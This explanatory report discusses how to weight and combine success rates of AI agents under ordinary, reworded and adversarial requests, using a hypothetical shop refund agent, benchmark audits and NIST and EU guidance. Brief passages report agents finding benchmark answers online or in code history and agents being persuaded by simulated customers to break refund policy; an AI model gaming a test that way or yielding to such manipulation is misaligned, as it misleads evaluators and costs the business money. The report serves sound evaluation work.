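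Multiplication is better justified when one component is worthless without another. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (Liu and Ren, 2026) measures whether language models give their own view when asked for it and report expert opinion when asked for that. Liu and Ren combine three measures of how much a model's answers change, then multiply the total by up to 1.25 if the model's position stays consistent. They use a multiplier because consistency should strengthen the evidence of a real change but not substitute for one. Removing it would reverse the order of only two of the 28 pairs in their ranking of eight models.

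The same reasoning applies to capability, because adding consistency to a score gives credit to an agent that consistently fails. In *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026), a quarter of the composite score depends on how little an agent's ratings vary when it rates the same text five times. An agent that gave every text the same rating would get full marks for that quarter. The paper describes the composite as a convenience and "not a validated measure", and reports the components alongside it.

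Multiplying a success rate by consistency avoids rewarding useless agents but counts random failures twice. The erratic agent has a raw score of 80% and an outcome consistency of 0.36, so its combined score is 29%, which isn't its success rate at any job.

### What each scheme leaves out

The schemes differ in what they measure as well as in how they combine it.

| Scheme | What it combines | Rule | What it leaves out |
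|---|---|---|---|
| Corso and colleagues | Accuracy, two retention ratios, calibration, detection | Average | Repeatability |
| Mizrahi and colleagues | Best and average scores over prompts | Product | Attacks, repeatability, shifts other than wording |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Consistency, predictability, robustness | Average of averages | Accuracy and attacks, with safety reported separately |
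| Salla and colleagues | Calibration, retention, uncertainty | Average | Accuracy, repeatability |
| *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* | Classification, stability, retrieval of relevant passages, agreement | Weighted sum | Rewording, attacks |
| Fourati | Separate abilities | Generalized means, averaged | Rewording, attacks, repeatability |

Corso and colleagues come closest to covering all three problems, but they leave out repeatability. This matters little for their image classifiers, which normally give the same answer to the same image, but a great deal for an agent.

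The shop can calculate expected success from the success rates in each condition, using pass^k instead of the average success rate for any job that requires repeated success. It should keep the pass marks for attacks and serious violations outside the total, so that an agent can't make up for lost refunds by serving honest customers well.

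## Choosing the weights

Expected success weights each condition by how common it is, which is enough only if every failure does the same harm. The shop loses far more when it pays a fraudster than when it spends ten minutes on the phone with a wrongly refused customer, and it can set its weights to reflect that difference. A public leaderboard has too many different users to do that, so its designers have to choose weights another way, such as by asking people or comparing existing systems.

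### Frequency and cost

For each condition, let f be its share of requests, s the agent's success rate and c the average cost of a failure. Then

expected loss per request = sum of f × (1 − s) × c

An agent that always failed would lose the sum of f × c. Dividing the expected loss by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1:

adjusted score = sum of w × s, where w = (f × c) / (sum of f × c)

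A condition's weight is therefore its frequency times the severity of a failure (c), scaled so that the weights add up to 1. If every failure is equally severe, c cancels out and the score is the expected success rate.

Suppose ten minutes on the phone costs the shop $5 and a fraudulent refund costs it $150 on average.

| Condition | Share of requests | Cost of a failure | Share × cost | Weight |
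|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | $5 | $3.50 | 44% |
| Reworded | 28% | $5 | $1.40 | 18% |
| Attack | 2% | $150 | $3.00 | 38% |

Reworded requests are 14 times as common as attacks, but a successful attack costs 30 times as much as a failed reworded request, so attacks get about twice the weight of reworded requests. Over 1,000 requests, the steady agent loses $700 on ordinary requests, $420 on reworded ones and $1,800 on attacks, for a total of $2,920. The rival loses $315 on ordinary and reworded requests combined and $2,850 on attacks, for a total of $3,165. The steady agent scores 63% and the rival 60%, although the rival's expected success is much higher. The rival would score higher if a fraudulent refund cost less than $115.

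These weights represent savings that the shop can check against its accounts. One more percentage point of success under attack saves $30 per 1,000 requests, compared with $35 for a point on ordinary requests.

The main difficulty is estimating how often attacks will occur, which depends on the agent because fraudsters return to a shop that pays them. If the rival's weakness attracted twice as many attackers, its loss would rise from $3,165 to $6,015. Expected loss also doesn't show the risk of ruin. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $1,000, but a small shop might survive only the second. A pass mark handles that risk better than a weight does.

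Repeatability gets no weight of its own unless inconsistency has a separate cost, because random failures already lower the success rates.

### Asking users or experts

Indices that rank countries raise the same problem. The OECD and European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes several ways of asking people for weights. The simplest is to have each person divide 100 points among the measures and then average the results, which works for up to about a dozen measures. But the handbook warns that asking people how important something is seldom reveals what they would give up for it. For example, a manager who gives attacks 40 points hasn't said how many honest customers she would turn away to stop one more fraudster.

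Conjoint analysis gives a better estimate of the weights by asking people to choose between whole packages. The manager might choose between an agent that serves 90% of honest customers and resists 60% of attacks, and one that serves 85% and resists 80%. If she picks the second, 20 points of resistance are worth at least five points of service to her. After enough such choices, the evaluator can estimate the trade-off.

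In another method, the analytic hierarchy process, the manager compares two measures at a time on a scale from 1 to 9. The method includes a consistency check. If she rates attacks three times as important as ordinary requests, and ordinary requests twice as important as reworded ones, she should rate attacks six times as important as reworded requests. A very different answer suggests that her weights are unreliable.

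People also disagree about the right weights. *Weight Constrained DEA Measurement of the Quality of Life in Spanish Municipalities* notes that importance varies from one individual to the next, which makes any single set controversial. The average of their preferred weights may suit nobody. For example, if half of a leaderboard's users face constant fraud and want an 80% weight on attacks, and the other half face none and want zero, the average is 40%.

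Experts can use the same methods, and they know more than most users about how systems fail. Their specialties matter, though. The OECD handbook recommends that biodiversity experts, rather than bird specialists, weight a biodiversity index, and a panel of only security researchers might in the same way give too much weight to attacks. The handbook would leave the broadest trade-offs, such as the economy against the environment, to ordinary voters. Similarly, security experts can estimate how often attacks will happen and how often they will succeed, but the shop's owner should decide how much a loss matters.

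Experts may be more comfortable giving a range than a number. *The Use of Information Entropy and Expert Opinion* describes a method in which experts set a minimum and maximum for each weight, and an algorithm then picks the weights within those limits that separate the ranked items most clearly. The limits are a good idea, but maximizing separation is harder to justify for choosing an agent, because two agents that would cost the shop about the same should have similar scores.

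### Exchange rates between existing systems

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) derived its default trade-offs from the models it was ranking. The platform ran language models on the same data and hardware and measured their task performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. Robustness was how often a model's answer stayed the same after changes such as typos or paraphrases, and fairness was how often it stayed the same after changes to names or gendered words.

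The platform combined these measures into a Dynascore in five steps:

1. Express every measure so that more is better. Memory used, for example, becomes memory saved out of 16 gigabytes.
2. Sort the models by performance and compare each with the next one down. Divide the difference in the other measure by the difference in performance, ignoring the sign.
3. Average these ratios to get an exchange rate. If the rate is half a gigabyte per point of performance, each gigabyte saved is worth two points.
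4. Divide each model's result by the exchange rate to convert it into points of performance.
5. Take a weighted average, with half the weight on performance and one eighth on each of the other four measures.

Performance gets half the weight because equal weights would favour models that are fast and small but useless. Users can change the weights and see the models re-sorted immediately. If a user keeps performance at one half and doubles the weight on robustness to one quarter, each point of robustness makes up for twice as much lost performance. In an example on sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), Ma and colleagues moved weight from performance to speed and memory. FastText, a small older model, rose from last place to third, previously held by the much larger T5.

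The default weights can still produce strange rankings. On the same task, a baseline that gives every text the same label scored 36 for performance and FastText scored 53. But the baseline ranked higher, with a Dynascore of 57.9 to FastText's 57.4, because it never changes its answer and so gets 100 for both fairness and robustness.

These exchange rates probably don't reveal what users value. Ma and colleagues describe the rate in one passage as the trade-off users will accept and in another as the one model creators are making. But the differences between models also reflect what was technically possible, which neither group chose. Often there is no trade-off to observe. In three of the six neighbouring pairs on the sentiment leaderboard, the model with better performance was also more robust. The method assumes that the performance gain in such pairs should have reduced robustness, so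 it ignores the sign.

The rates can also depend heavily on one pair of models. On sentiment analysis, RoBERTa and T5 differed by only 0.54 points in performance but by almost five gigabytes in memory. In the published figures, that pair contributes over 60% of the total that determines the exchange rate for memory. Without it, saving a gigabyte would be worth more than twice as much.

Suppose the shop could choose only between the steady agent and the rival. The rival scores 15 points higher on ordinary requests and 35 points lower under attack, so the exchange rate would make one point under attack worth 15/35, or 0.43, ordinary points. The shop's own costs make it worth 0.86. A bank that lost $10,000 to each successful attack would also get 0.43 from these two agents, because the exchange rate depends on the agents' scores and not on the user's losses.

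Ma and colleagues fairly describe their rates as a starting point for users to adjust. Their conversion is useful for putting gigabytes and accuracy on one scale, but the shop doesn't need it because its success rates are already on one scale. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (Santhanam, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2022) recommends the Dynascore for ranking search systems and treats its weights as an explicit statement of values. One system in its comparison scored 39.4 on a measure of search quality and cost an estimated $4.03 per million queries. Another scored 38.0 and cost $0.45. Users will differ on whether the extra 1.4 points are worth about nine times the price.

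### Weights from human intelligence

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, applies a theory of human intelligence to the general-intelligence score that Hendrycks and colleagues built from ten abilities, each worth 10%. Reynolds objects that equal weights treat a system that can't store new memories as no worse than a slow one, although only the slow one can build on experience. The proposed replacement is

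weight = λ × g + (1 − λ) × s

Here g measures how strongly an ability correlates with general intelligence among human test-takers, and s is a judgement of how much other abilities depend on it. The evaluator varies λ from 0.6 to 0.9 and reports the range of scores next to the equal-weight score. In a hypothetical example, a system scores 58% with equal weights and 52% to 61% with the new weights.

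Publishing that range is good practice, but Reynolds's illustrative weights don't solve the original problem. Reasoning gets 14% and processing speed 6%, while long-term storage gets 7%, less than its equal share. A system with no lasting memory would lose fewer points than under equal weights. If memory is essential, it needs a pass mark. The human data also may not apply to AI systems. Reynolds acknowledges that they show only which abilities occur together, and hopes to update them with experiments that weaken or strengthen one ability in an AI system and measure the effect on the rest.

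Reynolds also proposes testing persistence separately from ability, because a model that scores 70% on reasoning today might score 30% tomorrow in a fresh session. There are three measures:

- Profile stability is how well a system keeps its pattern of strengths and weaknesses after a delay, a rewording or the loss of its tools.
- Durable learning is how much newly taught material it still knows after one, three and seven days, in new sessions without notes.
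- Error decay is how far its errors fall over several attempts with feedback.

Profile stability uses a correlation, so a system whose scores all halved would still get the highest stability score. Reynolds therefore requires evaluators to report average performance alongside profile stability. The proposal contains no test results, and its figures are illustrative.

Keeping persistence separate lets each user decide how much it matters. The shop's agent doesn't need to remember Mei Davis from one chat to the next, so durable learning could have zero weight there. A research assistant that works on one project for months would need a high score.

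### Fitting weights to later performance

Once systems have been in use for a while, an evaluator could look for the weights that best predict how well they did. Reynolds also suggests this, with success in deployment, user satisfaction or success on long tasks as possible outcomes to predict. The evaluator would fit the weights on some systems and check the predictions on others. Unlike a survey or a panel, this method could use evidence from deployment to correct a bad guess about the weights.

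Fitting the weights to deployment outcomes takes far more data than most evaluators have. With ten agents and three weights, chance could easily produce a good fit. Companies also seldom deploy agents that did badly in tests, so the data would include few of the low scores that matter most for rejecting an agent. Rare attacks are especially easy to miss. An attack that happens once every two years on average has about a 78% chance of not happening in a given six months, and a model fitted to such a period would give no weight to resisting it.

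The choice of outcome is also a value judgement. Satisfaction ratings would be a poor choice for the shop, because customers who get refunds by fraud would be satisfied too.

Some statistical methods set weights without using outcomes. Principal component analysis derives them from how measures vary together. The OECD handbook explains that these weights correct for overlap between measures and don't reflect their importance. Another method, "benefit of the doubt", gives each country the weights that favor it most. In the handbook's ranking of 23 countries by technological achievement, this method left Finland, Sweden and the United States tied for first. A leaderboard that let each AI company choose its own weights would have a similar problem with ties.

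### Equal weights

Most country indices use equal weights, which are easy to explain and which an evaluator can't adjust to favour a particular system. But the OECD handbook points out that equal weights are still weights and can disguise the lack of any basis for choosing others.

The weights also depend on how the evaluator groups the tests. With three rewording tests and one attack test, weighting each test equally gives rewording 75% of the total. Putting the three rewording tests in one group and weighting the two groups equally reduces that to 50%, even though no agent has changed.

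An evaluator can check a set of weights by working out the costs it implies. Dividing each weight by the condition's frequency gives the relative cost of a failure. With the shop's use mix, equal weights are correct if a failure costs $5 on an ordinary request, $12.50 on a reworded one and $175 under attack. The $175 figure is plausible, but a failure doesn't cost the shop two and a half times as much when the customer says "flask" instead of "bottle", so the shop should give rewording less weight. Equal weights are a reasonable default only when nobody can estimate the frequencies or costs, and even then the evaluator should report how the results change with other weights.

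### Weights hidden in the scale

A formula can also contain weights that don't look like weights. The composite score in *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment*, for an agent that rates texts from 0 to 1, is

0.40 × classification + 0.25 × (1 − 5 × deviation) + 0.20 × retrieval + 0.15 × calibration

The deviation, 0.030, is the standard deviation of the agent's repeated ratings of one text, averaged over three texts. The other three parts had perfect scores, so the deviation alone lowered the composite from 1 to 0.962. Without the factor of five, the composite would have been 0.992.

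The factor multiplies the penalty for deviation by five, so the same penalty without it would require a weight of 125% instead of the stated 25%. The stability part also has no lower limit of its own. If the ratings were as scattered as possible, the deviation would be about 0.55 and the stability part would fall from +0.25 to −0.43. This drop of 0.68 is larger than the 0.40 available for classifying every text correctly.

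The paper justifies the factor on the grounds that a deviation of 0.10, its limit for calling the agent stable, should remove half of the marks for stability. That choice is defensible, but a reader who looks only at the 25% will underestimate its effect. An evaluator can avoid the confusion by stating how much a typical change in each measure affects the total. Here, a rise of 0.10 in the deviation lowers the total by 0.125.

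### Nominal and effective weights

Even without a scaling factor, a component's nominal weight, the one in the formula, can differ greatly from its effective weight, which is its influence on the final ranking. Suppose agents score from 0.10 to 0.90 under attack and from 0.90 to 0.95 on repeatability, and each measure has a weight of 50%. Attack scores can move an agent's total by up to 0.40, but repeatability can move it by only 0.025. If the agents are spread evenly over both ranges and the two measures are unrelated, the total will put about 98% of pairs in the same order as the attack scores alone. It will agree with repeatability on only 52% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

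Psychometricians calculate a component's effective weight as

covariance of the weighted component with the total / variance of the total

In this example, the effective weights are 99.6% for attacks and 0.4% for repeatability.

Correlations between scores also affect how much each one influences the total. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration after scaling all three to the same spread. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are unrelated to both, teaching explains 66% of the variation in the total and publications only 23%. (The shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.) An AI evaluator who gave equal weight to two rewording tests and one attack test would have the same problem if agents' scores on the two rewording tests were strongly correlated.

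Paruolo and colleagues checked six published indices, including two university rankings, and found that the stated importance of a measure often differed greatly from its actual influence. In many cases, correlations between the measures meant that no set of positive weights could produce the intended influence. Where a solution exists, *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) provides an algorithm that searches for weights that bring each measure's influence as close as possible to its target.

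Whether an evaluator should make this correction depends on what the weights mean. *Step 5*, a set of European Commission training slides by Kovacic, distinguishes weights that express importance from weights that express trade-offs. In a weighted sum, weights always work as trade-offs, because they determine how many points on one measure make up for a point lost on another.

The shop's weights are trade-offs in money, so it shouldn't correct them for how much the agents' scores differ. However much attacks cost, they shouldn't affect the choice if all the agents resist them equally well, but they should dominate it if the agents differ enormously. A common correction rescales every measure so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. A gap of 0.05 in repeatability would then count as much as a gap of 0.80 under attack, and the shop could choose an agent because of a difference its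 customers would never notice. Rescaling makes more sense for measures without a natural unit, such as ratings of writing style. In either case, publishing the effective weights next to the nominal ones shows readers which measures decided the ranking.

### Testing whether the weights matter

The evaluator should fix and publish the weights before seeing any results. The steady agent and the rival have the same equal-weight average, so anyone who knows their scores can make either one win by changing the weights slightly.

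The evaluator then varies the weights over a range they can defend, such as the one between the experts' lowest and highest estimates. A range from zero to 100% is too wide to be useful, because almost any ranking will change somewhere within it. Suppose the shop's advisers expect between 10 and 40 attacks for every 980 honest requests, and expect each successful attack to cost the shop between $50 and $300 on average. The shop is also considering a third, cautious agent that succeeds on 75% of ordinary requests and 65% of reworded ones, and resists 80% of attacks. The table shows which of the three agents has the lowest expected loss.

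| Attacks per 980 honest requests | $50 per success | $150 per success | $300 per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Rival | Cautious | Cautious |
| 20 | Rival | Cautious | Cautious |
| 40 | Cautious | Cautious | Cautious |

The cautious agent comes first in seven of the nine cases, but the full order of the three agents matches the central case in only five. The lead switches between the rival and the cautious agent when the number of attacks times the loss per successful attack equals $1,400, for example at 20 attacks and a loss of $70 per successful attack. The shop can compare that figure with its own fraud records, which is easier than deciding whether attacks deserve a weight of 22% or 38%.

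With many systems, the evaluator can summarise the changes in rank by the average number of places moved, as the OECD handbook does for countries. In the handbook's technology ranking, replacing equal weights with those from the analytic hierarchy process moves countries by only 1.6 places on average. But South Korea rises from fifth to second and the Netherlands falls from sixth to eleventh, while Finland stays first under all five weighting methods compared. A buyer cares most about the top of the list, so the evaluator should also report how often the top system changes.

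The handbook recommends varying the other choices along with the weights, because they can matter more. With equal weights, switching from an arithmetic mean to a geometric mean, in which high scores make up less for low ones, moves South Korea from fifth place to sixteenth. For AI systems, the evaluator should also let each success rate vary within its margin of error. Otherwise a ranking may look stable under every set of weights and still change when someone runs the tests again.

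A sensitivity test can also settle a question while the weights are still undecided. In the shop's example, the steady agent never has the lowest expected loss, regardless of how many attacks there are or how much they cost. The shop can therefore rule it out before agreeing on the cost of a fraudulent refund.

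## A complete assessment, from test runs to report

Suppose the shop is choosing between two new agents, A and B. All figures in this example are invented. The shop runs each agent five times on the same 100 tasks, then tests both with customers' own wording (the shifted condition) and with hostile requests.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 70 | 78 |
| Tasks solved in four runs of five | 20 | 0 |
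| Tasks never solved | 10 | 22 |
| Raw score | 86% | 78% |
| Score on shifted requests | 70% | 74% |
| Score under attack | 38% | 60% |

Agent A's raw score consists of 70 points from the tasks it always solves and 16 from the 20 it usually solves. Under attack, an agent succeeds if it makes no improper payments. Each hostile request gets one attempt, so the shop can weight the result by the share of its requests that are hostile. It couldn't do that with a score for surviving 40 attempts in a row, because that score would describe a whole campaign instead of a single request.

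### Which agent comes out ahead

Agent A's 8-point lead on ordinary requests disappears if a task counts only when three runs in a row succeed. On A's 20 unsteady tasks, pass^3 is 40%, so they add 8 points to its score instead of 16, and both agents get 78%. If the shop required four successes, B would lead 78% to 74%. But each customer needs a request handled only once, so the shop should use the raw scores here.

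Expected success depends on the use mix:

| Ordinary / shifted / attacked | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 25% / 5% | 79.6% | 76.1% |
| 40% / 40% / 20% | 70.0% | 72.8% |

To find where the lead changes, hold shifted requests at 25% and call the attacked share x. Agent A is 8 points better on ordinary requests, 4 points worse on shifted ones and 22 points worse under attack, so its lead in points is

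8 × (0.75 − x) − 4 × 0.25 − 22x = 5 − 30x

The lead is zero when x is one sixth, so B is ahead if attacks make up more than one in six requests. That would be an unusually high rate of fraud for a shop.

If the shop counts the costs of failure, however, it should prefer B. When 5% of requests are attacks, 11 more attacks succeed against A than against B in every 1,000 requests. If any other failure costs $5, A saves the shop $230 over those requests by serving honest customers better. B is therefore cheaper whenever a successful attack costs more than about $21. At the $150 assumed earlier, the shop would lose $5,515 per 1,000 requests with A and $4,095 with B. A shop that tolerated only a 1% success rate for attackers would reject both.

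Multiplying each raw score by its two retention ratios gives 0.31 for A and 0.57 for B. Each product is lower than the agent's score in its worst condition, so neither is a success rate at anything the shop tested. The product also falls when the raw score rises and the other scores stay the same, because it equals the shifted score times the attack score, divided by the raw score. If A improved to 95% on ordinary requests and stayed the same elsewhere, its product would fall to 0.28.

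### How certain the lead is

If the 100 tasks stand for a larger population of requests, the 8-point raw lead has a standard error. The variance of the task success rates is 0.088 for A and 0.172 for B. Without pairing the tasks, the standard error is

√((0.088 + 0.172) / 100) = 0.051

or about 5 points. The 95% interval runs from −2 to 18 points, so A's lead could be chance.

A paired comparison subtracts B's result from A's on each task and calculates the standard error from those differences. If both agents find the same tasks hard, that shared difficulty cancels out. How much pairing helps depends on which tasks B fails:

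| B's 22 failures | Standard error | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 on tasks A never solves, 12 on A's unsteady tasks | 2.7 points | 3 to 13 points |
| All 22 on tasks A always solves | 5.7 points | −3 to 19 points |

If the results overlap as in the top row, the scores of 86% and 78% are good evidence that A is better on ordinary requests. If they follow the pattern in the bottom row, the agents have different strengths, and the shop might do better to send each kind of request to the agent that handles it. Both patterns give the same totals, so the shop needs the results for each task.

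The crossover is uncertain too. If the true raw lead were one unpaired standard error smaller or larger and the other gaps stayed the same, the crossover would move from 17% attacks to about 5% or 25%. With the smaller paired error, it would move to about 11% or 21%. The 4-point difference on shifted requests could easily be due to chance, but the 22-point difference under attack is about three times its standard error, even without pairing.

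### What the report should contain

A reader should be able to recalculate the adjusted score and substitute their own weights. For the invented case, the report might contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Booking returns and refunds without a clerk's approval |
| Raw and stressed scores | A: 86%, 70%, 38%. B: 78%, 74%, 60% |
| Conditions | Model versions, settings, tools and dates; who reworded the requests; the attack budget and the age of the attacks |
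| Runs | 100 tasks, five runs each, same tasks for both agents; unfinished runs count as failures |
| Uncertainty | A's raw lead is 8 points, with its paired 95% interval |
| Formula | Each success rate times its share of requests, added up |
| Weights | 70%, 25% and 5%, from the shop's own records, fixed before testing |
| Crossover | B leads if attacks exceed one request in six, or costs less if a successful attack costs over $21 |
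| Kept out of the total | Pass marks, and a count of serious violations with the worst one described |

The grid of results by task and run should accompany the table. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers ask evaluators to publish task-level results, the variation between runs, and the spread of failures by severity.

The conclusion should claim no more than the tests support. They show that A solved more ordinary requests, but they don't support calling A the more reliable agent, because A has less repeatable results and lower scores in both stressed conditions.

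### Testing the formula and the answer keys

An evaluator can test a formula in minutes, before running any agent. Raising any one success rate should never lower the total, and an imaginary agent that fails every task should score near zero.

Wrong answer keys take longer to find. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked τ-bench task by task and found some that an agent would fail by following the policy. In one retail task, the key required the agent to exchange an item for an identical one, which the shop's policy forbids. In an airline task, the key required a $150 certificate for a delay, although the policy allows one only after the passenger changes or cancels the booking.

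Because of this audit, Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) finished their own audit before learning of this one and found 25 faulty tasks, as they report in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had errors in the database or grading. Removing those tasks raised average pass^5 across 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. Since the faulty tasks were half of the set, these averages imply that average pass^5 on them was only about 1.6%.

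Faulty tasks can also hide differences between models. Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on the original airline tasks and on their corrected version:

| Model | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first after the correction. The original ranking means little, because a score on 50 tasks has a standard error of up to 7 points, but the corrected 20-point gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3-Thinking is harder to attribute to chance. Besides repairing answer keys, the team added detail to the 31 of 50 instructions it judged too vague, which may have made some tasks easier.

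The retail tasks matter more to the shop. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that errors limited scores on these tasks to around 92%, so a 99% pass mark can't be met.

Some adjustments conceal wrong answer keys. Suppose an agent correctly solves 80% of ordinary requests and 70% of reworded ones, but a fifth of the keys are wrong, spread evenly. Its scores fall to 64% and 56%, but its retention ratio is still 0.875. Consistency scores can also stay high, because an agent that gives the same correct answer in every run is marked wrong every time on a faulty task. Rabanser and colleagues found that removing the faulty tasks improved predictability but did not reliably improve consistency or robustness. Predictability improved because the wrong keys had made agents look overconfident when their confidence was justified.

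The auditor's choice of tasks to check affects which errors they find. Kirgis and colleagues started with tasks that almost no agent solved and tasks on which the better agents did worse. This finds keys that reject correct answers efficiently, but it will miss keys that accept wrong ones. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, has a similar limitation. Its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently but was marked wrong on, so the error rate for the whole benchmark is still unknown.

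Manually checking a random sample of tasks gives an estimate of the share that are faulty. *SALUS* (2026) reports such a check on 200 of the 1,534 tasks in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. It found 68 faulty tasks, or 34%, with a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 41%. The benchmark's maintainers had changed only 21 of those 68 in their update, so a recent update doesn't guarantee that tasks are free of faults.

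The shop should check every task that neither agent ever solved, plus a random 30 of its 100 tasks. If nine of the 100 were faulty, the random sample would include at least one of them about 97% of the time. τ-bench's maintainers have marked the original release by Yao and colleagues as outdated and issued corrected tasks in March 2026 under the name τ³-bench, so anyone quoting a τ-bench score should name the version.

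### Reading what the agents did

A correct answer key still doesn't show how an agent reached its result. Kirgis and colleagues list cases of agents finding benchmark answers online or reading a solution in a project's code history. They advise evaluators to compare how often this happens in successful and failed runs. If it happens almost entirely in failed runs, it hasn't inflated the score much.

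The records can also show that an "ordinary" test already contains attacks. In 13 of the 25 airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound, the simulated customer had instructions to push the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy about four times as often. An evaluator who used that set for the raw score and then deducted points for attacks would count some of the same weakness twice. Moving the 13 tasks into the attack condition would prevent this.

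Reading every record in full would take too long, so Kirgis and colleagues used language models to search the records, then checked the results by hand. Critics object that this introduces another unreliable grader. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting one kind of behaviour in a finished record is much easier than completing the task. Their reply is reasonable as long as people check a sample of the labels.

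A person with an hour to spare should start with the steps that change something, such as a refund or a cancellation, because those are where an agent can lose the business money. In Cuadron and colleagues' data, they made up only 14% to 18% of steps. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each additional mismatch with the reference solution in the number of such steps cut the odds of success by 96%, versus 19% for steps that only looked something up. Part of that difference comes from the grading, since τ-bench compares the final database with the correct one.

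### Fragile rankings

A lead in the average can depend on a few tests. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, compared every pair among up to 20 top models on each of ten public leaderboards. A leaderboard might average over datasets or, like MMLU, over subjects. Oh called a lead fragile if at least one of these was true:

- The average gap was no more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the gap across tests.
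- The leader was ahead on 60% of the tests or fewer.
- Removing a fifth of the tests or fewer could reverse the order.

More than half of the leads were fragile. On MMLU, they were most fragile among the ten best models, the ones buyers are most likely to compare. Rankings based on all 57 subjects were about as fragile as rankings based on seven.

A model whose lead is fragile because it is far better at one thing is still the right choice for someone who needs that thing. Removing one test at a time shows what the lead depends on. With equal weights, agent B leads agent A 70.7% to 64.7%. Without the attack test, A leads 78% to 76%. The choice therefore depends mainly on the attack results, and the shop should spend any remaining budget on making them more certain.

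### Training for the test and outdated attacks

Once a robustness test is public, developers can train on it. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising for reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security. A model trained on a published set of typos and paraphrases may improve on those without improving on real customers' messages.

New rewordings can show whether a model has learned the published ones. Suppose agent A scored 78% on a published set and 70% on a set the shop's staff wrote after A's model was released. The new set might be harder, so the shop should also test an older model, released before the published set, on both sets. If the older model does equally well on both, A has probably learned the published changes, and the shop should use the 70%.

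Old attacks make new models look more robust than they are, for the same reason. GPT-5.4's small loss on AgentDojo, whose standard attacks date from 2024, may be an example. Evaluators can check whether the attacks still work by running them on a model with a known weakness. If the attacks fail there too, the test has probably stopped working. If they succeed, the attacks still work, but the evaluator doesn't yet know whether an attacker who adapts to the new model could defeat it.

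Better attacks could change the shop's decision as well as its scores. If adapted attacks lowered agent A's score under attack to 35% and agent B's to 45%, B's advantage would shrink from 22 points to 10. The crossover would move from 17% attacks to 28%, and B would be cheaper only if a successful attack cost more than $46.

No number of tests can prove that an agent withstands every possible attack. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove a general version of this for testers who can send inputs and see outputs but can't look inside the system. If exactly one of a million possible messages causes a failure, and nothing about the system hints at which, a tester has to try half a million to have an even chance of finding it. Real failures tend to cluster around similar messages, so testers often find them sooner, but finding none doesn't prove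 that none exist.

Averages don't have this problem, because a random sample of requests gives a sound estimate of average success on requests of that kind, however the agent works internally. The report can therefore give expected success with an interval. For attacks, it should state how many the evaluator tried and how many succeeded, and avoid the word "secure".

### What NIST and the EU ask for

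None of the official guidance prescribes a formula for an adjusted score. NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version by early December. The draft recommends that evaluators define their objective, choose benchmarks that fit it, look for bugs, quantify uncertainty and qualify their claims. It also suggests reporting results for individual tasks and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

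NIST's draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want it to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement. That is right for anyone who reports repeatability, but someone who needs only an average may do better to spend the money on more tasks.

NIST's AI 800-3, a report from February 2026, recommends that evaluators state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and disclose the assumptions behind their statistics. For agents A and B, evaluators would state whether the 8-point lead applies to these 100 tasks or to all similar requests.

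Two later drafts cover related problems. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) was open for comment until 6 October. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it offers a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own assessments instead of relying on a standard test. That suits the shop, because no public benchmark reflects its costs and customers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft on measuring how much advanced AI adds to what people can do, with comments due by 22 February 2027. This draft is more relevant to evaluators of dangerous capabilities than to the shop.

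International guidance has the same gap. The best-practice document from NAAIMES excludes agent-specific tests and the interpretation of results. For agent-specific tests, it refers readers to sources including NIST's unfinished draft.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is law, but it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A shop's returns agent probably isn't high-risk. High-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifetime. The provider must state the system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and resist outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses, including with adversarial inputs.

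The article sets no minimum score and no weights. Because it makes accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separate duties, a high average wouldn't excuse a failure in one of them. A provider would therefore need to keep a result for each. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date by up to 16 months for most of these systems, so providers should check which date now applies to theirs.
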